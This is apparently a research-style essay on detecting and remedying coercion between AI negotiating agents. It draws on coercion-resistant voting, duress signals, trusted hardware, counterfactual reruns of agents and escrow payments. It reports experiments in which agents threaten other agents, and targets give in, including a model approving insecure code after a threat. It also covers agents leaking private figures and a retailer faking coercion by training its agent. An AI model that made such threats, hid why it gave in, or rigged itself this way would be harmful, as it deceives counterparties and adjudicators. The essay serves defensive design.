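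A threat that rests on reputation alone would not appear in any log. If every retailer knows that the supplier cut off the last customer who refused, the supplier's agent only has to name a price. An adjudicator could look at how the supplier treated earlier customers, but a clean record can never prove that nobody made a threat. These measures are all proposals, and the retailer's agent may remain the only witness, so it needs a way to report a threat without the supplier finding out.

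### Fake credentials in electronic voting

Cryptographers studied a similar problem in online elections, where a coercer can stand behind the voter or demand her password. Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005), in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, proposed a scheme that lets the voter appear to obey. It works as follows:

1. Before the election, a registrar gives each voter a secret number, or credential, over a channel that the coercer cannot tap. The registrar then publishes the voters' names with encrypted copies of their credentials.
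2. When the coercer demands the credential, the voter makes up another number and hands that over. The coercer can't check it against the published list, because the list is encrypted.
3. The coercer casts a ballot with the fake credential. Every ballot carries its credential in encrypted form, so this one looks like any other.
4. The voter casts her own ballot with the real credential through an anonymous channel.
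5. The counting authorities shuffle the encrypted ballots so that nobody can trace them. They then test whether each ballot's credential matches one on the list, without revealing whose it is, and discard ballots that match nothing.

Juels and colleagues define success with a game. A coin toss decides whether the voter hands over a fake credential and votes as she likes, or hands over the real one and doesn't vote. The coercer has to guess which she did. They then compare this coercer with an idealised one who learns only the final vote count. The scheme resists coercion if the difference between the two coercers' chances of guessing correctly is negligible:

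|P(real coercer guesses correctly) − P(idealised coercer guesses correctly)| ≈ 0

The definition allows for what the vote count reveals, because no scheme can hide that. Suppose a coercer orders one voter to abstain and knows that the hundred others will vote. A total of 101 would show that she disobeyed. The coercer also learns how many ballots had invalid credentials, so Juels and colleagues suggest that the authorities or anyone else could add invalid ballots as "chaff". The voter's safety therefore depends on the coercer being unsure what other people did. This will be a problem for a negotiation, which may involve only two parties.

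The scheme also fails if coercion starts too early. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) found that a coercer could defeat Civitas, a voting system based on the same idea, by demanding the voter's private key before she registered. Votegral, a newer system by Allen, Tellenbach and colleagues (2025), has voters register in person, which reduces how much they must trust the registrar or their own hardware. According to *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), the original scheme's definition appears to need a patch before any scheme can satisfy it, and the step that discards ballots may leak information to coercers.

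### Panic passwords

Clark and Hengartner's *Panic Passwords* (2008) examines a simpler device, already common in burglar alarms. The owner has a normal code and a panic code, which might be the normal code with its last two digits swapped. Both codes open the door, but the panic code also calls the police. Clark and Hengartner distinguish the visible response (the door opening) from the hidden reaction (the call).

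They assume that the attacker knows how the system works, sees whatever the victim types, and can make her log in repeatedly. He can also make her write down both codes and pick one at random, which gives him an even chance of avoiding the alarm.

Whether two codes are enough depends on what the attacker wants. A burglar fails if the alarm goes off even once, so forcing the owner to enter both codes guarantees failure. A robber at a cash machine may be content with a single normal withdrawal. If the panic code dispenses marked notes, he can demand one withdrawal with each code and sort out the notes later. Clark and Hengartner propose locking the account whenever somebody enters two different codes within a short period, in either order, so that the robber can't use the lock to work out which notes are good.

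A lock doesn't stop an attacker who can keep coming back, such as an employer who wants to control an employee's vote. One proposal for this case is a password of five dictionary words, with any other five dictionary words acting as a panic password. The victim can't run out of false passwords, and the system rejects many typing mistakes because they produce non-words.

### A signature that means "under threat"

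An AI agent could use the same idea when it signs an agreement. The retailer would give its agent two keys, one for normal use and one that means "under threat". Both would produce an acceptance that satisfies the supplier, but the mediator could tell which key the agent had used. No one appears to have published an experiment testing this with negotiating agents.

A threatened agent can't report safely just by switching to an unrelated signing key. *Funkspiel Schemes* (Håstad, Jonsson and colleagues, 2013) considers a smartcard that does this when it detects a break-in. An attacker who has some of the card's earlier signatures can see that the new ones don't match. In a negotiation, the supplier's agent has to check the retailer's signature anyway, so it would notice a different key immediately.

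They solve this by attaching a separate code that only the intended receiver can check. In one version, the card encrypts the code with the receiver's public key, so an attacker who breaks in can't tell whether the card still holds its original secret. The retailer's agent could sign every message with its ordinary key and attach an encrypted code for the mediator, so that the codes for "normal" and "under threat" would look equally random. The ordinary signature should also cover the code, because otherwise somebody could corrupt it in transit and set off a false alarm.

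The mediator could treat the whole negotiation as suspect after one such signal, so that making the retailer's agent sign again and again would not help the supplier. The retailer must also set up the codes before bargaining begins, over a connection that the supplier doesn't control. If the agent could replace them on request, the supplier would demand new ones.

The supplier must also be unable to inspect the agent. If the supplier can read the agent's private reasoning, or runs the platform that hosts it, it will see the decision to send the signal. Even an agent on a secure machine may reveal that decision in conversation. The developers of the MACH Alliance prototype had to stop their negotiators from leaking private figures in ordinary sentences, and caught figures written as "9.168k" and in full-width digits. An agent could as easily reveal that it had sent the signal by writing "I'm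 accepting this for now". It would be safer for a separate program to choose the code and hide the choice from the model that writes to the supplier.

That program would have to recognise threats. The review environments give some reason for optimism, because when targets rejected a request after a threat, they named the coercion 80% of the time. Agents that give in may report coercion less reliably.

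The mediator's response to a signal is the hardest thing to hide. If the mediator freezes the payment a minute after the signal, the supplier will know why. Freezing other deals at random as decoys works badly against a supplier that knows it made a threat. Suppose half of all threatened agents send a signal, and the mediator freezes every deal with a signal and 5% of the others. If a supplier makes a threat and its deal is then frozen, the probability that the retailer's agent reported it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%. A fixed waiting period for every deal would reveal nothing until it ended.

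A duress signal in a negotiation can stay secret only temporarily, even with a waiting period, because nobody can cancel a supplier's price rise without the supplier noticing. In an election, by contrast, the authorities can ignore a coerced ballot without ever telling the coercer. Until the supplier notices, the retailer can look for another supplier, and the mediator can copy logs before anybody deletes them. The signal is also a dated protest, although courts have yet to rule on a protest that the other side couldn't see.

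The recipient also has to take the signal seriously. Håstad and colleagues describe Lauwers, a radio operator for the Allied underground in Holland whom German agents captured in 1942. He was supposed to garble every sixteenth letter of his genuine messages. In two earlier messages that letter had fallen in the word "stop", so he persuaded his captors that his security check was to misspell "stop". He then transmitted for them without the real check. The staff in London were used to poor telegraphy and assumed he had made a mistake. A mediator that receives many careless or dishonest signals may start to ignore them too, so misuse needs a deterrent.

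### Opening the record only in a dispute

Complete records can expose price limits, other buyers' offers and perhaps trade secrets, and a firm that expects its opponent to read them later will tell its agent less. A partial solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that runs a program without letting even the computer's owner look inside. It can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running.

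*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this hardware to the sale of inventions. An inventor has to describe an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has heard it may no longer want to pay. In their design, both sides' agents bargain inside the protected environment. The program releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree, and deletes everything if either withdraws. In their model, an inventor who could earn 40% of an idea's value on their own would get 70% by selling it this way.

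This design destroys the evidence that an adjudicator would need. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), a failed negotiation leaves no transcript, and after a successful one the principals receive only the final agreement. A supplier's agent could make threats inside the environment and leave only a contract at $1.40. But the program can control every message that reaches an agent during the talks, so it could enforce the single permitted channel much better than a marketplace rule could.

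A program for ordinary trade could keep an encrypted transcript instead of deleting it. Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting a secret between several hardware providers, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to read it. In the same way, five organisations might each hold part of the transcript's key, and any three could open the transcript for an adjudicator if a party filed a dispute or the retailer's agent sent a duress signal. If neither happened within a year, they would delete their parts. As far as published work shows, nobody has built this for coercion claims.

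Stephenson and colleagues also estimate how valuable a secret such a group can protect. Suppose *k* providers have to collude to steal a secret worth *ω*, which they would share equally, and each pays a penalty *C* if anyone detects the theft. If each provider's breach has a probability *p* of detection, stealing doesn't pay as long as

*ω* ≤ *kC* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*

When *p* is one half, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to the penalty, and three providers with one worth up to 21 times the penalty. The calculation treats detections as independent, which they would not be if all three providers used the same flawed chip. Stephenson and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks on the hardware could expose the contents.

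Splitting the key also means that a supplier with enough influence over three of the five organisations could suppress the evidence of its own threat, because the other two can't open the record without a third. This risk matters more here than in the sale of an invention. Parties might also file a weak complaint just to discover the other side's price limit. Sending the record only to the adjudicator would prevent this, but a supplier accused of making a threat has to see the messages in question to answer the accusation. The adjudicator could show the supplier only those messages.

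For most supply contracts, keeping an encrypted record seems worth the risk of a leak, since a price limit is soon out of date. The details of an invention stay valuable for longer, so when negotiating over one, the program could delete the technical description and keep only the messages about price and conditions.

Language models are not yet good at judging whether such an environment is safe. In 2,000 runs, Bottazzi and Park had ten models answer a buyer's questions about an invention and scored how much the models disclosed on a scale from 0 to 1. They simulated the environment and its attestations.

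| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| No protected environment | 0.303 |
| Protected environment, no proof | 0.445 |
| Protected environment, valid attestation | 0.468 |
| Protected environment, failed attestation | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation. A valid attestation raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure from 0.237 to 0.640, but GPT-4o and two other models disclosed less with one than with no proof. On average, an unsupported claim of security accounted for most of the increase in disclosure. A supplier's agent could exploit this by telling the retailer's agent that a channel is confidential and inviting it to report any threats there. An ordinary program should therefore check the attestation, and the agent should send reports only through a channel that has passed this check.

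## Deciding whether a threat produced the agreement

A complete record can prove that the supplier's agent threatened to stop deliveries and that the retailer's agent then accepted $1.40, but not that it accepted because of the threat. It may have accepted because of an invoice in the same message, or because it is a poor negotiator that accepts most prices. An adjudicator can investigate the cause by reading the transcript, comparing the terms with what similar agents usually agree to, or running the retailer's agent again without the threat.

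### Finding threats in a transcript

Language models can already do much of the work of reading transcripts for threats. Smith and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 grade the transcripts from their review and scheduling scenarios. One grader read each conversation and decided whether the attacker had expressed a threat. It counted ultimatums, statements that refusal would harm the target or someone else, and threats to go to managers, lawyers or regulators. It did not count urgency about a deadline unless the attacker tied some harm to refusal.

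Another grader quoted each threatening passage and recorded whether the attacker was threatening the target itself or a named person, such as a project lead. This grader's input left out the attacker's instruction, so the instruction couldn't bias it toward finding coercion. To identify punishments carried out with tools, Smith and colleagues checked the tool log instead of using a model.

They then paid 247 people to check the graders on 300 transcripts. Two people independently read 53 of these.

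| Question | People who agreed with the grader | Pairs of people who agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Did the attacker express a threat? | 82% | 77% |
| Does this passage deserve its coercion label? | 83% | 77% |
| Does this passage deserve its false-claim label? | 85% | 77% |

Some of this agreement is luck. A statistic called kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

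On the question about threats, the grader agreed with people 82% of the time. Kappa was 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 62% agreement, so the observed agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Two people agreed with each other no better, with a kappa of 0.39, but that figure is rough because so few transcripts had two readers.

A better model may not remove much of this disagreement. Smith and colleagues examined 48 cases in which people had rejected a grader's judgement, most of them about questions other than threats. Only 12 were clear mistakes by the grader, and in half of those it had labelled a threat or a punishment as persuasion. Nearly all of the other 36 came from ambiguous written instructions.

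An adjudicator would need different instructions than these graders had. A retailer with a genuine claim may tell its supplier that it will sue, but these graders would count that as a threat. They also ignored some tactics that matter in trade, such as offering to undo harm already done if the target complies. For example, a supplier might stop deliveries on Monday and offer on Tuesday to resume them at $1.40.

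### The reasons a target gives

In the three review scenarios, targets gave 943 approvals after a threat. Their approval messages contained 71 sentences that mentioned the threats or their consequences, and none gave them as a reason to approve, though one might expect some targets to admit it if the threats had produced many of the approvals. In one code review, Claude Sonnet 4.6 quoted a policy that made organisational consequences irrelevant, wrote "I am setting all of them aside completely", and approved the insecure code.

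The threats were also mixed with other possible causes of agreement. Of the 943 approvals, 99.7% came either at the target's first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case. A false claim appeared in 42% of the coercion transcripts and could have misled the target even without a threat. The 42% is uncertain because when Smith and colleagues audited 104 transcripts, 23% of the flags for false claims were mistaken. They corrected the main types of error before calculating the figure.

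They offer two readings of the targets' silence. The first is that the targets approved because of the arguments alone. These approvals would not be coerced, because theories of coercion usually require the victim to comply in order to avoid the threatened harm. The second is that the targets gave in to the threat and used the arguments to save face. People and states that give in to a threat often cite some other reason, because openly backing down would damage their reputation. A language model trained on human writing might do the same.

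Both interpretations predict the same transcript, so reading it more carefully won't show which is correct. In 77% of cases where targets rejected a request after a threat, they said the threat had no bearing on their assessment. The code reviewer said much the same and then approved. An adjudicator therefore can't treat such a statement as proof that the threat had no effect.

The timing of the approvals is a little more informative. In the coercion runs, 58% of approvals came at the target's first reply, when the approval rate was 0.7 percentage points higher than in the control runs. Roughly nine in ten of these early approvals would therefore have happened without the instruction to coerce. But this comparison uses overall rates from thousands of runs, so it can't identify which early approvals depended on the instruction.

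Models have so far done badly when asked to name the cause. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark on which the best system found the step responsible for an agent's failure about 14% of the time. Current models would probably do better, but they would still have to choose between explanations that fit the same transcript.

### One-sided terms

AI agents often reach lopsided deals when nobody has threatened them, so the price may not be better evidence of a threat than the conversation. If a retailer's agent suddenly agrees to pay 40% more, that is suspicious, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent was threatened.

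Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models negotiate over real products, including electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer's agent had a budget, and the seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost. The agents could make offers, accept or walk away, but they were given no instructions to threaten anyone and no special means of doing so. When DeepSeek-R1, a strong model, bought from weaker models, the sellers received 9.5% less on average than DeepSeek-R1 did when it sold to a copy of itself. GPT-3.5 did worst as a seller, receiving 14% less. Weaker buyers paid DeepSeek-R1 up to 2% more.

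Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in about 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in about 8% as a seller. Several models also paid more than the listed retail price when they had a large budget. In the examples Zhu and colleagues print, the seller asked about the budget, the buyer revealed it, and the seller raised its price to match. An adjudicator who saw only the contract might well suspect a threat.

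These are old models, but later studies have found the same problem with newer ones.

- **Capability.** In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The figure was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the strongest.
- **Provider.** When models in that study bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer's average share of the gains was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. How patient the prompt told each agent to be affected the split even more.
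- **Information.** Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, varied which agent knew the other's price limit. Sellers running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 68% of the gains when only the buyer knew both limits, but 29% when only the seller did. Game theory predicts the opposite. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, and the informed ones moved towards them.
- **Style.** In the MIT competition, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, found that agents with more dominant instructions captured more value when they reached a deal. Their measure of dominance covers assertiveness and firmness, though some of these agents may also have made threats.

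In Anthropic's market with real goods, the average price was $18.63 when the stronger model represented both sides and $24.18, about 30% more, when the stronger model sold to the weaker one.

The supplier's $1.40 is well within the range of such results. The supplier could get $0.95 elsewhere and the retailer can resell at $1.60, so trade between them creates $0.65 a unit. At $1.40 the supplier gets $0.45 of this, or 69%, which is almost exactly the share that the uninformed Sonnet 4.6 sellers got from haggling over groceries.

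Terms can also look fair when a threat produced them. If the supplier raised the price from $1.00 to $1.05 by threatening sabotage, the retailer would still keep about 85% of the gains. A test based on how the gains are split would miss the threat.

Bad terms are therefore a reason to investigate a deal. Weak models sign many loss-making contracts, so a contract like that from a weak model is little evidence of a threat. An adjudicator should be far more suspicious if one of the strongest models signed it. A marketplace operator could establish more precisely which prices are normal by running ordinary negotiations between the same two model versions and recording the range. In the retailer's case, the most suspicious fact is probably that the same two agents had been trading at $1.00 a month earlier.

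### Running the agent again

The legal question is what the retailer's agent would have done without the threat. When the threatened party is a person, judges have to infer the answer from circumstances because they can't replay the decision. With software, an adjudicator can sometimes do a counterfactual rerun, which means restoring the agent's earlier state, removing the threat and observing what the agent does.

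Researchers already use similar methods to find out why agents fail. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from a list of search results and replays the agent from that step, keeping everything before it identical. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes single turns in a conversation with an assistant. Shah's software can edit an agent's message history or replace a tool's output, then run the agent forward many times. No published study appears to have applied such a method to a threat between negotiating agents, but the retailer's case would need only a small adaptation:

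1. Restore the retailer's agent to its state just before the threatening message arrived.
2. Deliver the original message, let the agent continue until it accepts or refuses, and repeat this 200 times.
3. Restore the same state, deliver the message without the threat, and run the agent another 200 times.
4. Compare how often the agent accepted $1.40.

The test must be repeated because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can accept once and refuse the next time. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success. That rule would be too generous to a party claiming duress. If an agent accepts 78% of the time whether or not it is threatened, there is still a 71% chance (1 − 0.78⁵) that it will refuse at least once in five runs without the threat.

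Repeating the original message guards against mistaking an effect of restoring the agent for an effect of changing the message. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls this kind of control a paired placebo. It restores the agent, replays its original action and lets it continue, just as it does with a changed action. Because both sets of runs restore the agent, any difference between them comes from the changed action.

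Suppose the retailer's agent accepts in 78% of the runs with the threat and in 31% of those without it. The difference is 47 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22 / 200 + 0.31 × 0.69 / 200) ≈ 0.086

or about 9 points. The true difference is therefore probably between 38 and 56 points, far too large to be an accident of sampling.

### What to put in place of the threat

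The result depends on what the adjudicator replaces the threat with. Deleting the whole message would remove the invoice along with the threat, so the rerun would measure the effect of both. Substituting a friendlier offer would exaggerate the threat's effect, because the supplier was never going to make that offer. In the scheduling experiment, an assistant that refused to compromise seems to have done as well as one that made threats. The replacement should therefore keep the price, the arguments and the firmness, and leave out only the threatened harm that the supplier had no right to impose.

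If the supplier threatened sabotage, the adjudicator only has to cut one sentence. If it threatened to break its contract, the adjudicator should replace the threat with a message that lets the agent in the rerun assume deliveries will continue at $1.00 for the rest of the term. The message might read: "We are asking for $1.40 because our costs have risen. We will honour the contract if you decline." Both parties should see the wording before the runs start, because otherwise either could dispute it after learning the result.

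The supplier's later messages can also reintroduce a threat that the adjudicator has removed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* keeps the user's recorded messages fixed and changes only what the assistant said. An adjudicator who kept the supplier's recorded messages fixed in the same way would leave in later lines such as "you know what happens if you refuse." The adjudicator could instead edit every such message or let the supplier's agent reply live. A live reply is more realistic, but it requires access to the supplier's agent as well, and that agent may repeat the threat unless somebody forbids it.

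When a negotiation contains several threats, the adjudicator can rerun it from different points. Shah notes that rerunning an early step also changes every random choice after it, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter. He identifies the cause as the last step where rerunning the agent still significantly changes the outcome. If the retailer's agent almost always accepts when rerun from a point before the threat, even when no threat follows, it was probably already going to accept.

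### From a percentage to a legal standard

In most commercial cases, the test in English law is whether the retailer would have refused "but for" the threat. The 47-point difference doesn't directly show whether it would have, because the figure describes many runs and the dispute concerns one agreement.

Imagine 100 negotiations just like the real one. The agent would accept in 78 of them with the threat and in 31 without it. At most 31 of the 78 acceptances would have happened anyway, so the threat was decisive in at least 47. The probability that it was decisive in the real negotiation, given that the agent accepted, is therefore at least

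(78 − 31) / 78 ≈ 60%

The probability that the threat produced the agreement could be as high as about 88%, because the agent would accept in 78 of 100 negotiations with the threat and refuse in 69 of 100 without it, and 69/78 is about 88%. Civil courts normally decide on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not. The minimum probability meets that standard whenever removing the threat more than halves the acceptance rate.

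The retailer's case is closer than the 47 points suggest. With 200 runs of each kind, the minimum could be anywhere from about 50% to 68% because of sampling error. A thousand runs of each kind would narrow that range to 56% to 64%, so an adjudicator should do more runs before ruling on a case like this one.

The more lenient standard in Barton v Armstrong requires only that the threat was one of the reasons for agreeing, so a smaller effect could satisfy it. If the acceptance rate fell from 78% to 66% when the threat was removed, the probability that the threat was decisive could be as low as 15%, but the adjudicator would still have good evidence that the agent took the threat into account.

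A simple rerun can miss a reason completely when another reason was enough by itself. Suppose the supplier's agent sent a threat and a genuine invoice, and the adjudicator tests all four combinations, with these invented results:

| Acceptance rate | Without the threat | With the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Without the invoice | 10% | 80% |
| With the invoice | 95% | 95% |

The bottom row shows that the invoice alone would have persuaded the agent, so the retailer fails the "but for" test. The top row shows that the threat alone would usually have worked too.

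Shah's software divides responsibility in such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each factor adds across all possible orders of arrival. The threat adds 70 percentage points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 35. The invoice adds 85 if it comes first and 15 if it comes second, an average of 50. Together they account for the whole rise from 10% to 95%. In an artificial test where a failure required two steps to go wrong, the software gave those steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45, and gave a third, irrelevant step a score of about zero.

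A share of 35 points would support the retailer under the lenient standard. But this is evidence of how the agent tends to respond, so an adjudicator would still have to infer that it responded the same way in the disputed negotiation.

### Obstacles to a reliable rerun

The adjudicator needs access to the retailer's agent to test it, but the retailer or the company that supplies its model controls that access. A hosted model may also have changed or disappeared by the time of the dispute. Testing a different model could reverse the result, since the targets in the scheduling experiment gave in at very different rates. Even an unchanged hosted model may respond differently to the same input, because the provider's servers process requests in varying batches. Shah therefore reports how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. He found that a model run on a local machine with a fixed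 random seed reproduced them exactly.

A saved conversation may omit hidden state that influenced the agent, such as its long-term memory or a stock level it looked up. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, notes that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services all limit replay tests. It recommends saving environment snapshots and random seeds as well as text. *ReplayRCA* avoids the problem by using only predictable environments and checking that every recorded observation recurs byte for byte before it changes anything. An adjudicator could require the same check for everything up to the threat.

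When the adjudicator reruns the negotiation without the threat, the agent may do something it didn't do in the real one, such as ask another supplier for a quote, and there will be no recorded answer to give it. The adjudicator could run the negotiation once with a good quote and once with a bad one. If the results differ, they can't decide the case from the reruns alone.

An agent may behave differently if it realises that the rerun is a test to help decide a lawsuit. A rerun should contain fewer clues than most tests, because everything up to the threat comes from a real negotiation, but a wrong date or a disconnected tool could still reveal it. The runs with the original threat help check whether the rerun is realistic. If the agent gave in to the threat in the real negotiation but does so in only 3% of these runs, either the real outcome was a fluke or the rerun has failed to recreate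 the conditions.

A retailer could make its agent look coerced by instructing it to accept any price after a threat and to refuse the same price otherwise. The rerun would show 100% acceptance with the threat and none without it, and the retailer could try to cancel any such contract it regretted. It could hide this behaviour by training it into the model instead of writing it in the instructions.

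If the retailer had to file a fingerprint of the model, its instructions and its saved state before bargaining, it at least couldn't alter the agent undetected afterwards. The adjudicator could also run an ordinary agent through the same negotiation. American courts protect unusually timid people, so a large difference in how the two agents respond shouldn't automatically defeat the claim. But if only the retailer's agent gives in, and only to threats that would let the retailer cancel, the retailer ought to explain how it built the agent.

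### Base rates and a staged procedure

A platform that handles thousands of agreements a day can't rerun them all, so it would need an automatic detector to choose which to examine. Even if the detector is good, most of its alarms could be false. Suppose 2% of 10,000 agreements are coerced, and the detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would then flag 180 coerced agreements and 490 that weren't coerced.

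| | Coerced | Not coerced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags are correct, or about 27%. A platform that cancelled every flagged agreement would cancel nearly three sound ones for each coerced one. If the true rate of coercion were 0.2%, about 3.5% of flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true rate, because no study has documented such threats between deployed agents. The detector's error rates are also invented. The human check on the graders doesn't supply real ones, because it measured how often humans and graders agreed rather than how often the graders were right.

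A second test makes a flag more likely to be right because coercion is much more common among flagged agreements than among all agreements. Suppose the platform tests the 670 flagged agreements again, with the same error rates. It would confirm the flags on 162 coerced agreements and about 25 others, so about 87% of the confirmed flags would be right. It would also wrongly clear another 18 coerced agreements.

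This calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Two graders that read the same transcript would probably make many of the same mistakes, such as treating a stubborn negotiator as a threatening one. If the second test wrongly confirmed 20% of the sound agreements instead of 5%, only about 62% of the confirmed flags would be right. A rerun is a better second test than another reading of the transcript because it uses different evidence.

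Doing the reruns late also costs less. A typical run in Smith and colleagues' review and scheduling scenarios took about 273 seconds, so 400 full runs for one agreement would take about 30 hours one after another. Running them in parallel would be much faster, but the platform would still have to pay for every run. Testing the 670 flagged agreements would take 268,000 runs, and testing all 10,000 agreements would take four million.

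These figures suggest the following order:

1. **Screen every agreement.** A program looks for threats in messages and tool logs, for duress signals, and for prices outside the usual range for those model versions. A flag at this stage should only make the platform save the record and both agents' states, since most flags will be wrong.
2. **Read the flagged agreements.** A different model quotes the alleged threat, and the adjudicator compares it with the contract and the marketplace's rules. A supplier whose contract has expired may refuse to sell, so many cases should end here.
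3. **Rerun the disputed ones.** If a party challenges the agreement and the threat was illegitimate, the adjudicator tests whether it changed the outcome. Both sides first approve the edited message or state their objections to it.
4. **Decide on all the evidence.** The adjudicator considers the rerun together with the retailer's alternatives, any protest and the supplier's answer to the complaint.

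A complaint can take the place of a flag in the first step, because a threatened agent may know something that no log contains.

Some cases will reach the third step without a usable agent to test. The adjudicator would then have to rely on the transcript and the terms, despite their ambiguity. In an ordinary commercial dispute, it seems fair for any remaining doubt to count against the retailer if it failed to save its own agent's state. But if the supplier's sabotage destroyed that state, the supplier should have to prove that its threat made no difference.

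## Suspending, cancelling and reversing a coerced agreement

An adjudicator can respond to coercion at several stages. In the earlier example, the supplier's contract at $1.00 has six months left to run. The adjudicator can keep the $1.40 price from taking effect, hold the money during an investigation, let the retailer cancel, reverse past payments, or award compensation for anything that cannot be returned. Acting early leaves less to undo, but the adjudicator then has less evidence, because reading the record and rerunning the agent take time.

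### Refusing to register the agreement

A marketplace could enforce only the agreements it has registered, and refuse to register the $1.40 price if a detector finds a threat. At that point no money has moved and no third party has relied on the price.

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for paying agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The client places the price of a job in escrow, meaning that a program holds the money until an evaluator approves the work. The client can also attach a "hook", a second program that runs before most steps and can block them. A hook could check for unresolved reports of coercion before any money enters escrow. But the client chooses the hook, so a supplier could demand a job without one unless the marketplace made it compulsory.

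Refusing registration can also hurt the retailer, because the supplier may then carry out the threat that the retailer's agent was paying to avoid. False alarms would add to the damage, since nearly three in four of the detector's flags were wrong in the earlier calculation.

Making the agreement provisional would be gentler. Agents Unleashed's *Where Agents Make the Deal* proposes a standard list of ways for a negotiation to end, including "conditional agreement pending approval". The supplier could start delivering under such an agreement while the marketplace checks how the agents reached it.

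### Holding the money during a challenge period

Escrow lets the goods move while the payment waits. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, build on an escrow system that Coinbase and Shopify introduced in 2025, which works as follows:

1. The buyer authorizes a payment, and the money moves into escrow for a limited time.
2. After delivery, an operator captures the payment, which sends it to the seller.
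3. If the sale falls through, the operator voids the payment and the buyer gets the money back.
4. If the operator does nothing before the time limit, the buyer can reclaim the money without anyone's help.
5. After capture, the operator can still refund the buyer until a second deadline.

The retailer could pay $1,000 a month directly and put only the $400 increase into escrow. The supplier would still receive the price in its contract, and an adjudicator that found coercion could return the $400 without having to recover it from the supplier. At 10% annual interest, an honest supplier would lose only about $2.30 by waiting 21 days for the $400.

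But the challenge period may end before the retailer can safely object. Mohammadkhani and colleagues suggest about 24 hours for shipped orders and 72 hours for invoices and on-site services. Those periods may be long enough to notice a missing parcel, but a supplier would only have to keep up its threat for three days to outlast the longer one. Their design also pays the seller before either period starts, so a buyer who wins a challenge needs a refund. They have not yet measured how a deployed version performs.

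For coercion, the period should probably start once the retailer can object without losing its deliveries, with an outer limit of perhaps six months so that suppliers can eventually close their books. The interest on $400 would still be only about $20.

Agents already use escrow. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined 669 feedback records on the Base blockchain that were linked to payments through x402, a protocol that lets agents pay for online services. All but one of the payments went through the same escrow contract, because one marketplace sends every job through it. The result therefore doesn't show that sellers generally accept escrow.

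### Disputes under current payment protocols

The best-known payment protocols do little to help a threatened party. In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026), Mohammadkhani and colleagues describe x402 as building payment into a request for a web resource. They say its basic payment is irreversible, so the buyer depends on the seller to send the money back separately.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* specifies signed mandates and receipts that the parties can use as evidence in a dispute, but does not cover how disputes are resolved. The mandates could prove that the retailer had authorised its agent to pay $1.40 but would not reveal a threat.

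OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* explains that the merchant handles refunds and chargebacks under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI developed with the payment company Stripe. In the retailer's case, the merchant is the firm that made the threat.

None of these protocols is a settled standard. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) reports that x402's transaction volumes have fallen significantly and that OpenAI has withdrawn its checkout pilot. There may still be time to add a procedure for handling coercion before firms depend on one design.

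Stone's draft on disputes between agents goes much further. It sets a $1,000 limit for AI arbitrators, so a dispute over the retailer's monthly bill of $1,400 would go to humans. The retailer would have 14 days to file, the money could stay in escrow for 21 days, and the arbitrators would have 24 hours to rule. They could split the payment, returning $400 to the retailer and releasing $1,000 to the supplier.

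But the draft has no category for duress. A party can complain that a signature is invalid, an agent exceeded its authority, or the goods were late or unsuitable. The supplier delivered the right goods on time at the price in the signed agreement, so none of these complaints applies. The nearest category may be a dispute over capacity, which the draft sends to an outside forum after freezing the payment and refunding the buyer.

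The default rules are also risky. If nobody objects in time, the seller gets the money, although a threatened buyer may have good reason to stay silent. If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund. That would help the retailer here, but if a large retailer had threatened a small supplier into selling too cheaply, the same rule would reward the threat. A procedure for coercion should instead keep the disputed money frozen until somebody rules on the dispute.

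### Letting the victim decide

An adjudicator that finds coercion should let the victim choose whether to cancel the agreement, as the law does with a voidable contract. Suppose the contract had expired and the supplier obtained a price of $1.40 by threatening sabotage. By the time of the ruling, other suppliers charge $1.50. The retailer would earn $200 a month under the coerced agreement but $100 a month buying elsewhere, so automatic cancellation would cost the retailer $100 a month.

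The choice needs a deadline, because otherwise the retailer could wait to see whether prices rose or fell and then choose whichever outcome paid better. Fourteen days might be reasonable, counted from when a person at the retailer knows about the threat and can act without suffering the threatened harm.

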